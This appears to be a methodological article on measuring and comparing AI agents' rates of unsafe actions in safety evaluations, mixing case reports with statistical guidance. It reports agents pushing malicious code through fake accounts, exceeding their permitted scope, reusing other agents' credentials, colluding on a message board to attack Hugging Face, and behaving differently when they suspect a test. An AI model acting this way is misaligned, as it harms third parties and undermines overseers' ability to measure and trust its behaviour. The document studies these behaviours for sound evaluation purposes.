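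A setting that was the same for every model could still affect only one of them. Whenever an agent asked the user a question, it received the same automatic reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement. Souly and colleagues examined the effect of this reply in ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most in early testing. Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, and in 44% of runs it treated the automatic reply as permission. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A reply of "no" would probably have lowered Astra's rate of unsafe actions without changing the other two models' rates.

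Petri also lets the model playing the environment go back to an earlier point and try again, for instance after the agent has noticed a mistake in the simulation, so one run can have several branches. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), an earlier investigation of whether models would sabotage safety research, describes three ways of scoring such a run: by its last branch, by whether the behaviour occurred on any branch, or by the average over all branches. If an agent acts unsafely on the first of three branches and safely on the other two, the run scores 0, 1 or one third, respectively. When runs are scored by any branch, models that cause more restarts have more chances to fail.

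Opus 5 played the environment, classified what the agents did, and was also one of the eight models tested. It may judge its own style of reasoning differently from that of another company's model. Human review of the judges' work reduces this risk, and only an extremely biased judge could produce a difference as large as 60% versus 1%.

The rates are fairly repeatable when the protocol stays nearly the same. GPT-6 Astra scored 29% in an earlier study by Souly and colleagues and 32% in the later one, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 6% and 7%, and GPT-5.5 scored 0% in both. Adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" had a much larger effect. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most, it attempted delivery in 26 of 50 runs without the sentence and 4 of 49 with it. The researchers tried the sentence only on Astra, so its effect on the ranking of the models is unknown.

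### AISI's replay of the July attack

Järviniemi and colleagues also let other models take over the most serious attack of the July exercise. They stopped the transcript where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, had the scaffold summarise the work so far, and gave each model up to 50 turns to continue from the summary with simulated tools. They then added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, such as a note that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise. They ran each of ten models 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for a total of 225 runs per model.

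A run counted as continuing the attack if the agent completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer. Agents continued the attack in 42% of runs. Mythos 5 did so most consistently, continuing in every run even with all 16 clarifications in place. When the researchers added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack.

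The models between these extremes behaved very differently here than in the 100 scenarios. GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 frequently continued the attack, although in the scenario test one had attempted no deliveries in 500 runs and the other only one in 300. Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently continued the attack.

At the same point, AISI also asked the models directly whether attacking would harm a real person, and those that went on to attack often said yes. This mismatch depends on the question. When AISI asked only whether the maintainer was real, answers and actions differed clearly in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and at most slightly in the others. An evaluator who only interviewed the models would have missed much of the behaviour.

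### Anthropic's replication

Anthropic based its test on a different event, Mythos 5's upload of a malicious package to PyPI. In the simulated version, the only solution was outside the stated scope. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

| Set-up | What counted | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
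|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July exercise, open internet | At least one unsafe action | 21% | 3% | – | – |
| AISI's 100 scenarios | Attempt to deliver malicious code | 60% | 7% | 1% | 0.3% |
| AISI's replay | Continuing or preparing the attack | Every run, even with 16 clarifications | Frequent | Frequent | Frequent |
| Anthropic's replication | Severely harmful action | About 80% | – | About 30% | About 30% |

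### How Opus 5 can score both 1% and 30%

Part of the difference may come from what each test counted. To reach AISI's last stage, an agent usually had to get through the sign-up checks, where many runs stalled, and then submit code. The replay counted preparation, which was a much easier threshold to meet. If AISI had used "developed and tested an attack" as its main measure for the 100 scenarios, GPT-5.5 would have scored above zero.

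The starting point affects scores for a similar reason. In the scenarios, the agent had to think of attacking an outsider, decide to do it and carry out the early steps. In the replay, Mythos 5 had already done all this. Suppose a model starts such an attack in 2% of runs and, once one is under way, continues it half the time. It will score 1% in a test that starts before the decision and 50% in one that starts after it, even though its tendencies are the same. The replay therefore measures whether a model will abandon a bad plan it has inherited, while the scenarios also measure whether it will come up with one.

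Anthropic's task also had no permitted solution. AISI's scenarios were discouraging, with a list of failures at the start, but the agent still had legitimate leads to try, and turns spent on those leave fewer for misconduct. July's faulty prompts, which ruled out the network that the intended solution required, give some idea of how strongly the lack of a permitted solution can push a model towards misconduct. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 had ten runs with such prompts and tried to attack the forbidden route in seven. This measure differs from the count of nine runs with unsafe actions on the live internet, since the forbidden route lay inside the range, but 70% is much closer to Anthropic's 80% than to July's overall 21%.

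The tests also differed in the range of scenarios they covered. AISI averaged over 100 scenarios, some of which rarely led agents to act unsafely, whereas Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5 comes from a replication of one incident. The choice of scenarios can greatly affect the rate. GPT-6 Astra's was 52% in the ten scenarios that had most often led it to act unsafely in early testing, but 29% overall.

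Neither organisation changed these features one at a time, so their results don't show how much of the 29-point difference each feature caused. A useful next step would be to run Opus 5 in Anthropic's task with and without a permitted solution and score both versions by AISI's five stages.

### Which findings held across the set-ups

Mythos 5 had the highest rate of unsafe actions in every test. This was true on both the real and simulated internet, for both new attacks and those already under way, and in tests by both AISI and Anthropic. This is good evidence that Mythos 5 is more prone to unsafe actions than the other models in these comparisons. The evidence would be stronger if the tests were less alike. All of them were hacking challenges, and AISI and Anthropic designed the later ones to resemble things Mythos 5 had already done. A test based on one model's known failure is more likely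 to elicit failures from that model than from models that typically fail in other ways. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in a better result for its own model and still found Mythos 5 to be an outlier for recklessness and biased reasoning.

How far Mythos 5's rate exceeded those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 depended on the test, so a single figure would be misleading. Mythos 5's rate was about seven times GPT-5.6 Sol's in July and nearly nine times in AISI's scenarios. That ratio was fairly stable, but the difference grew from 18 percentage points to 53. Against Opus 5, the difference was more stable, at 59 points in AISI's scenarios and about 50 in Anthropic's replication, but the ratio fell from about 60 to less than 3. A claim that Mythos 5 is "60 times worse" than Opus 5 would be correct for AISI's scenarios but far too high for Anthropic's replication.

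The order of the remaining models is also uncertain. AISI's scenarios put GPT-5.5 level with Opus 5.5, but the replay separated them clearly.

### Why evaluators can't make test awareness equal

Test awareness is a model's suspicion that it is being tested or that its surroundings are simulated. Evaluators can't set this test condition directly. If they show two models the same fake website, one model may recognize that it is fake when the other doesn't.

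An agent's suspicions about its situation can raise or lower its rate of unsafe actions. If it thinks a maintainer is fictional, it may attack because it expects nobody to be hurt, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is in real use. The model would look safer than it is if the agent suspected a test of its alignment and behaved better than usual as a result.

In 89% of its runs in AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for every other model. Astra's 32% rate of attempted delivery may therefore overstate how often it would attempt delivery on the real internet. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the test was for, it identified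 alignment as at least part of the purpose 45% of the time, so it could often recognise the test when prompted.

However, a model's statement that its surroundings are fake is not always a sincere inference. GPT-6 Astra once argued that a file's fingerprint was artificial because it had 63 characters instead of 64, but it had miscounted. It often described the same target as real at some points in a run and simulated at others, and it sometimes attacked a target it had earlier called probably real. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked models whether the maintainer in the July attack was real. Mythos 5 often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though human developers use such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. All those they observed favoured the conclusion that the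 maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model.

This is another reason not to use an agent's stated beliefs to decide whether a run counts as unsafe. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating unsafe runs as important evidence of misalignment even when the agent called its environment fake. They point out that OpenAI found models reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. Evaluators can still report in how many unsafe runs the agent said its environment was fake.

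Testers can also make a simulation more convincing, but only up to a point. In the case study on sabotage, Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion that comes from the environment, such as a tool that returns an impossible result, from suspicion that comes from the task itself. They built a scaffold that closely imitated Claude Code and asked models to tell its transcripts from records of real use. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests than real use did. A perfect imitation of GitHub won't stop a model from noticing an unusual opportunity to misbehave. Suspicion of this second kind does less damage to the test if the model would meet the same task in real use, because it would arise there too.

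In the case study, awareness of being tested also varied between models in the same scenarios. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases, compared with 17.1% for an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. However, the early Opus 4.5 was slightly better at recognising the sabotage tests when asked. The two measures rank the models' awareness in opposite orders, so an evaluator who relied on only one would be wrong about the order on the other.

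### Better training or better recognition of tests

The newer Claude models' low rates have two main explanations. One is that Anthropic improved its training, and the other is that the models became better at recognising tests and behaved well because of it.

Anthropic favours the first explanation, as a hypothesis. It found that biased reasoning had generally decreased across its production models, and that Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 had the lowest rates on a new test of it. Adding more alignment exercises to training also reduced biased reasoning on that test. This is better evidence than a trend across releases, because Anthropic changed the training and measured the result. But it measured reasoning on one test, not attacks on real outsiders, and it did not find a definite root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour.

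AISI is more doubtful and concludes that it can't confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment. In its scenarios, the Claude models that attacked least often were also the ones that most often suspected that they were in an alignment test. After reading transcripts from the replay, its researchers thought Opus 5.5's better behaviour might be partly due to such suspicions, which generally led models not to attack.

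Anthropic's and AISI's positions are compatible, although XenoSpectrum presents them as disagreeing. Anthropic says training may have helped, and AISI says the tests can't establish how much. Anthropic is also cautious about its own replication, in which Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. That result suggests another possible reason for the gap between 30% and 1%. If those models thought "this is fake" in Anthropic's test and "this is a test of my alignment" in AISI's, test awareness could have raised the first rate and lowered the second, though nobody has shown that this happened.

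To separate the explanations, an evaluator would need to vary how realistic a scenario is and check whether unsafe actions increase as the model becomes less suspicious that it is being tested. If a newer model stayed at 1% in versions it rarely questioned, better training would be the more likely explanation. If its rate rose towards Mythos 5's, that would suggest the model had been recognising tests.

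### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the limits of visible reasoning

Anthropic measured test awareness more directly for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages aren't comparable with AISI's 2% for Mythos 5, which comes from written reasoning in other scenarios.

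In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of that effect on the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because a reader who knows that awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts still can't tell whether the choice became safer, or how many unsafe actions to expect without it. Anthropic says it wants Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. A model that did so could suspect a test in every run without distorting its count of unsafe actions, so the effect of awareness matters more to a comparison than its frequency.

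Measuring either may become harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch an AI system's misconduct are weakening. Most of the awareness figures above depend, as many monitors do, on the models' visible reasoning. As that reasoning becomes less informative, a low rate of stated suspicion will be weaker evidence that a model mistook the test for a real situation. Evaluators will have to rely more on internal readings and on experiments that vary how realistic the test is.

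## Analysing small counts and zero counts

Chance can make one model look safer than another even when all models are tested under identical conditions. In July, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were unsafe, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. If AISI had repeated the exercise with nothing changed, both counts would probably have been different. Before drawing conclusions from this difference between the models, an evaluator has to work out how much counts this small can vary by chance.

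### How precisely a few dozen runs measure a rate

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the usual method for calculating confidence intervals in tests of language models. If a share p of n runs is unsafe, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of p. A 95% interval from a sound method contains the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. The usual method relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve.

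With few unsafe runs, the bell curve is a poor approximation. GPT-5.6 Sol's interval would run from −2.7% to 8.4%, although a rate can't be negative. A model with no unsafe runs in nine would get an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that its true rate is certain to be zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Those true rates were drawn evenly from 0 to 100%, whereas rates of unsafe actions are usually near zero, where the approximation is worst. A large number of runs doesn't always help, because the number of unsafe runs matters more. One unsafe run in 300 still produces an interval that starts below zero.

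Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The 95% Wilson score interval contains every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share. The standard error is calculated from each candidate true rate, not from the observed share. The interval always stays between 0 and 100%.

| Unsafe runs | Observed rate | Bell-curve interval | Wilson interval |
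|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, 9 of 43 | 21% | 9% to 33% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 1 of 35 | 3% | −3% to 8% | 0.5% to 15% |
| A model with 0 of 9 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 30% |

An older alternative, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but tends to be wider than necessary. Bayesian intervals do about as well as Wilson's. They start from a prior, an assumption about how likely each rate was before the test, and update it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, which is strange for rare misconduct. After nine runs with no unsafe actions, this prior gives a mean estimated rate of 9%. With so few runs, the evaluator should state the prior and repeat the analysis with a second one.

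### Testing the difference between two models

The Wilson intervals for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overlap between 11% and 15%. Treating any overlap as a sign that two models can't be told apart is too strict, because chance would have to raise one observed rate and lower the other at the same time. An interval for the difference is a better comparison. Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives an interval of 3 to 33 percentage points for the observed difference of 18.

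Fisher's exact test can be used for the same question. The two models had 78 runs in total, ten of them unsafe. If the models were equally prone to unsafe actions, those ten would be distributed at random among the 78 runs, and the chance that nine or more would be among Mythos 5's 43 runs would be 1.7%. Adding the splits in the other direction that are at least as improbable (none or one for Mythos 5) gives a two-sided p-value of 0.02.

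If the models were equally prone to unsafe actions, a split this lopsided would occur about 2% of the time. This does not mean there is a 2% chance that they are equally prone. A Bayesian calculation does give the probability of a hypothesis. With the flat prior that Bowyer and colleagues use, there is a 99% probability that Mythos 5's true rate is higher.

### Linked runs and comparisons chosen afterwards

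All these figures assume that the runs were independent, but some of the July runs weren't, because later agents reused material an earlier one had left on GitHub. If one of Mythos 5's nine unsafe runs would have been safe without that material, it is partly a repeat of an earlier event. The cautious remedy is to merge each such run with the run it drew on and repeat the test. AISI's post does not say how many of the nine were linked, so the table covers several possibilities.

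| Linked runs merged | Mythos 5's unsafe runs | p-value against GPT-5.6 Sol | p-value against the other six models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 43 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 8 of 42 | 0.03 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 7 of 41 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 6 of 40 | 0.11 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 5 of 39 | 0.20 | 0.015 |

Two linked runs are enough to raise the p-value for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol above 0.05, the conventional limit. Merging linked runs is a harsh correction, though, because an agent that finds a stranger's accounts and decides to use them has made its own choice. The fair answer therefore lies between the top row and the row for the true number of links. GPT-5.6 Sol's one unsafe run also used a token left behind by another agent, but it stays in the count because, by OpenAI's description, exposing a server to the internet didn't depend on that token.

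When runs strongly depend on each other, the number of runs can be a poor measure of how much evidence there is. METR (2026) investigated an attack on Hugging Face by agents in an OpenAI evaluation. Roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had found a way to communicate on a message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Because the agents were sharing plans, and a second evaluation might have had no message board and no attack, the 1,200 runs are closer to a single observation for estimating how often this happens. The usual formula treats the runs as independent, so its estimate of 58%, plus or minus three points, would understate the uncertainty.

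The p-value of 0.02 is also too low because people chose to compare Mythos 5 with the others only after it stood out. Seven models make 21 possible pairs, and the more pairs there are, the more likely one is to stand out by chance. For the claim that one model was worse than the rest, multiplying the p-value in the last column by seven corrects for there being seven possible outliers. The result is 0.002 with no linked runs, 0.04 with three and 0.10 with four. July's counts are therefore reasonable evidence that Mythos 5 stood out from the group and weak evidence that it is worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in particular.

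Collecting new data addresses this kind of selection better than any correction. The suspicion about Mythos 5 was already on record when AISI ran its simulated scenarios, so the selection doesn't affect Mythos 5's top rate there.

### What a clean record rules out

*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces a warning back to two medical statisticians, Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that observing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero. The highest rate that remains plausible is easy to calculate. A model with true rate r stays clean through n independent runs with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the 95% upper bound:

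r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 runs, 3/n is close enough.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 44 | 6.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The five models without an unsafe action in July had about nine runs each on average. Nine runs without an unsafe action are compatible with a true rate of up to 28%, which is above the 21% observed for Mythos 5. A model with a true rate of 21% would have a 12% chance of producing no unsafe actions in nine runs. The five models almost certainly don't all have a rate that high, since the probability of no unsafe actions in their 44 combined runs would then be about 1 in 30,000. But the pooled upper limit of 6.6% applies only to their average rate, so one model could be well above it if the others were below.

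Showing that a failure rate is low takes many more episodes if even one of them fails. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control policies in simulated environments, needs about 45 episodes without a failure to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%. With one failure, the same calculation requires 77 episodes. An evaluator who planned 45 episodes, saw a failure and then continued to 77 has slightly less than 90% confidence, because the model got a second chance to pass.

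Even when the bound on a single run is low, long use can also produce many unsafe runs. At a rate of 1%, a company that runs an agent 1,000 times should expect about ten. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for tasks with several steps, the risk over repeated attempts depends on how much progress the agent keeps after a failure. Suppose a dangerous task has four steps, and an evaluator starts the agent at each step ten times and sees no successes. With 97.5% confidence, the chance that the agent completes the whole task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts in deployment, provided every failure sends it back to the beginning. If the agent keeps each step it has passed, the same results support that claim for only ten attempts. The July agents had reusable accounts, which put them closer to the second situation.

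Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also have to assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step it reaches in deployment than at the same step when the evaluator places it there, which they can't check with their test.

### Behaviours too rare to find by repetition

Even 3,000 runs without an unsafe action are consistent with a rate of one in a thousand, and some risks matter at far lower rates. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with more than a billion people running agents, a failure with a one-in-a-billion probability could still happen many times. Such a failure is too rare to find by repeating the ordinary test.

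The paper uses importance sampling, a technique from classical statistics. The evaluator samples from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more readily, then weights each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model produces harmful outputs 10% of the time and their average weight is one in a million, the original model's rate is about one in ten million. The method requires access to the model's output probabilities, which outside evaluators often lack. It is even harder to apply to long agent runs, because each run's weight is a product of probability ratios over thousands of tokens, and a handful of runs can determine the whole estimate.

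*SCARCE* (2026) builds on the idea of splitting a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If an event has four stages and one case in ten passes each stage, its probability is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. By the paper's rule of thumb, simple repetition would need about a million samples to measure this probability well. Sampling each stage separately would need perhaps 4,000, in four batches of 1,000. The hard part is measuring how close a harmless output came to being a violation, which *SCARCE* learns to do from data.

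For agents, the five stages of AISI's simulated attacks would be a natural scale. But an evaluator would have to start many runs partway through an attack, and models behaved very differently when they continued an existing attack than when they had to think of one. So the starting points would have to come from the tested model's own runs.

### When one run produces many actions

A Poisson test comparing 17 actions with 2 overstates the evidence. The Poisson distribution is the standard model for counts of independent events, but several of the fake identities and messages were steps in one plan. The test gives a p-value of 0.002, one tenth of the value Fisher's test gives when it compares affected runs instead of actions.

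Mythos 5 averaged 0.40 unsafe actions per run across 43 runs. A Poisson model with that average predicts that about 14 runs would contain at least one unsafe action, but AISI found nine. The actions were concentrated in fewer runs than the model predicts, a pattern called overdispersion.

In a Poisson distribution, the variance of the counts equals their mean. The July totals for Mythos 5 don't list the actions in each run, but they are enough to calculate a range for the ratio of variance to mean. If the 17 actions were spread as evenly as possible over the nine runs where they occurred, the variance would be 1.6 times the mean. If they were spread as unevenly as possible, with nine in one run and one in each of the other eight, it would be five times the mean. The standard error of the action rate is therefore between 0.12 and 0.21, compared with 0.10 under a Poisson model.

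A negative binomial model allows for bunching. It gives each run its own underlying rate, so some runs are quiet and others very active, and the variance becomes

μ + μ²/k,

where μ is the mean number of actions per run and a smaller k means more bunching. For Mythos 5, k would be between about 0.1 and 0.7. For GPT-5.6 Sol, nobody can estimate k from a single affected run. An evaluator would have to assume that both models bunch their actions equally, and nothing in the data supports that.

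The cluster bootstrap avoids the assumption by resampling whole groups of results. Here it draws whole runs with replacement, 43 from Mythos 5's and 35 from GPT-5.6 Sol's, and recalculates the two action rates each time. Each run keeps all its actions, so the spread of the results reflects the chance that a run with many actions is drawn twice or not at all. The method breaks down when events are scarce. About 36% of the samples for GPT-5.6 Sol would leave out its only unsafe run, making the ratio between the models infinite. Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in small tests.

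With one affected run on one side, no model of the action counts can add much to a test of the affected runs.

### Repeated runs of the same scenario

Repetition creates a milder form of dependence. If a scenario tempts a model once, it will probably tempt it again, so five runs of one scenario tell us less than single runs of five scenarios. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how alike the runs of one scenario are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different scenarios and 1 if they always turn out the same. With m runs per scenario, the variance of the overall rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

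1 + (m − 1) × ICC

In AISI's simulated scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 attempted to deliver malicious code in 8% of 200 runs (m = 2), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7% of 500 runs (m = 5). Järviniemi and colleagues do not give an ICC, so we assume it is 0.5.

| Model | Runs | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 1.5 | 133 | 2.3 points |
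| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 3 | 167 | 2.0 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol had two and a half times as many runs as the other model, but they provided only a quarter more information. The two rates differ by 1 percentage point, give or take 6, so the test doesn't show which model is safer.

The assumed correlation of 0.5 could be well off. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the correlation within groups of related test problems and found 0.74 for maths questions generated from the same template and about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. Neither figure comes from repeated agent runs, but they make a plausible range. Over that range, the margin on the one-point difference goes from 4.5 to 6.7 points, and the conclusion stays the same.

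Ignoring the grouping can make an interval badly misleading. Qiu drew 100 maths problems in different ways and checked how often a standard 95% interval contained the true score. When each problem came from a different template, the interval contained it 99% of the time. With ten problems from each of ten templates, this fell to 51%. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that ignores this grouping.

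An evaluator with the full results doesn't need to know the ICC, because they can calculate the share of unsafe runs in each scenario and treat those shares as the data. AISI's test then has 100 observations per model, however many times each scenario was repeated. The same approach applies to the clean records in that test. Opus 5.5's 300 clean runs would put an upper limit of 1% on its rate of unsafe runs if they were independent, but if repeats of a scenario always agree, they are equivalent to 100 independent runs and the limit is 3%.

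This approach needs a reasonable number of scenarios. When Qiu took 40 programming tasks from only two projects, intervals from resampling whole projects contained the true score 53% of the time. With a single project they never did, because one project can't show how much results vary between projects. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from earlier results and multiplied the width of the simple interval by the square root of the design effect, which brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%. The July exercise had the same weakness, because all 122 runs took place on two ranges. Even a careful analysis of those runs would reveal little about how the models would behave on a third range.

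### Comparing models scenario by scenario

When two models face the same scenarios, an evaluator can subtract one model's rate from the other's within each scenario and then average the differences. Some scenarios tempt every model and others tempt none. In a comparison of overall rates, this variation adds noise, but it cancels out when each scenario serves as its own control. Miller gives the standard error of the paired difference as

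√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 r SE_A SE_B ),

where r is the correlation between the two models' results across scenarios. If r were 0.5 for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the margin on their difference would shrink from 6 points to about 4. This costs nothing except keeping the results for each scenario, and Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models. The gain disappears when one model is almost never unsafe, because its results then hardly vary and can't correlate with anything.

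For small counts with one run per scenario, the exact version of the paired comparison is McNemar's test. Suppose that in 100 scenarios both models were unsafe in 20, only model A in 12 and only model B in 3. An unpaired comparison of 32 with 23 gives a p-value of about 0.2. The paired test uses only the 15 scenarios where the models differed. Its p-value is the probability that 15 fair coin tosses would split 12 to 3 or more unevenly, which is 3.5%. Pairing the same runs therefore turns an inconclusive result into fairly good evidence that model A is worse.

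### Ranking many models

Readers of a league table tend to compare every row with every other. Eight models make 28 pairs, and if all eight were equally safe, testing each pair at the 5% level would be quite likely to produce at least one "significant" difference. Holm's method keeps the chance of any such false positive to at most 5%. The evaluator sorts the 28 p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/28, the next below 0.05/27 and so on, stopping at the first that fails.

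This analysis supports only part of the published order for AISI's simulated scenarios, again assuming an ICC of 0.5. Mythos 5 is clearly first, 28 points above GPT-6 Astra with a margin of error of 11 points, and Astra is clearly second. Below them, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol can't be separated from each other, and neither can the four models at or below 1%. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's 7% and Opus 5's 1% is also uncertain. Scaled down to the equivalent number of independent runs, the counts are about 12 of 167 and 2 of 167, which gives a p-value of 0.01. That would be convincing for a single comparison, but with 28 comparisons, Holm's method requires a p-value of about 0.006 or less at that point in the list.

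A table should give each model a range of ranks. The evaluator can resample the scenarios thousands of times, rank the models each time, and report the middle 95% of each model's ranks. Each round should use the same resampled scenarios for every model, to keep the benefit of pairing.

Unequal numbers of runs distort a safety ranking, and readers can see this from intervals but not from the ranks alone. If every model has a true unsafe-action rate of 10%, a model with nine runs has a 39% chance of recording no unsafe actions, while one with 43 runs has a 1% chance. The models tested least will therefore tend to rank as the safest.

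### How many runs to plan

AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts on one cyber range and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.37 for the difference. Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, which was the main purpose of the tests, but far too few to compare success rates.

To plan a comparison, an evaluator first decides on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two models with true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent runs needed for each is about

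n = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level.

| True rates | Runs needed per model |
|---|---|
| 21% and 3% | 50 |
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 8% and 7% | 10,900 |

Small counts and exact tests raise these numbers somewhat. The July exercise's 43 and 35 runs were slightly fewer than the first row requires, so it could reliably detect only a gap of 20 points or more. The last row shows why a test of ordinary size is unlikely to distinguish Opus 4.8 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

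Repeating scenarios multiplies the number of runs needed by the design effect. With five runs per scenario and an ICC of 0.5, detecting 10% against 5% takes about 1,300 runs per model, spread over 260 scenarios. Adding repetitions soon stops helping. At that ICC, 100 scenarios give no more information than 200 independent runs, however often they are repeated. In a similar example from Miller, a paired test with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the choice of questions. If the budget allows for new scenarios, writing them is usually a better use of it than repeating existing ones.

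Evaluators should also decide in advance when to stop testing. Someone who tests a model until its first unsafe run and then reports one divided by the number of runs will, on average, overstate the rate. If the true rate is 5%, the reported rate will average about 16%, because an early unsafe run produces a very high estimate that a late one can't offset. Safety may still require stopping at once, as it did in July. The evaluator should then report that an unsafe action ended the test and, once the cause is fixed, estimate the rate from new runs.

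## Adjusting when models were tested under different conditions

Significance tests can't correct for differences in test conditions. If one model had most of its runs in a set-up that makes unsafe actions more likely, and another had most of its runs in a set-up that makes them less likely, adding runs in the same proportions makes the estimated difference more precise but doesn't remove the bias. An evaluator can sometimes correct for this afterwards. In the invented example below, models A and B had 100 runs each, some with internet access and some without.

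| Unsafe runs | Internet on | Internet off | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16 of 80 (20%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 17 of 100 (17%) |
| Model B | 6 of 20 (30%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |

A has the higher overall rate of unsafe actions, but B has the higher rate both with internet access and without it. This happens because both models take unsafe actions more often with internet access, and A had access in 80 runs while B had it in only 20. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It can happen only if the condition affects the rate and the models' runs are divided differently between conditions.

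*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to be less biased on one attribute makes it more biased on others. The pooled results showed no such effect, but separating them by context showed significant deterioration in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

Evaluators should adjust for conditions they set, not for things the model did. In the invented example, the separate rates are the right ones to compare because the evaluator decided which runs had internet access. If the agents had decided whether to go online, A's heavier use of the internet would be part of its behaviour, and adjusting for it would hide some of what the test was meant to measure. Adjusting for run length causes the same problem when a model chooses to give up early.

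### Standardising to a common mix

The simplest correction is to calculate the rate each model would have if its runs were spread over the conditions in the same proportions. This is its standardised rate:

standardised rate = sum over conditions of (share of the condition in the mix) × (model's rate in that condition)

With equal shares for internet on and off, the rates are:

- Model A: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%
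- Model B: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%

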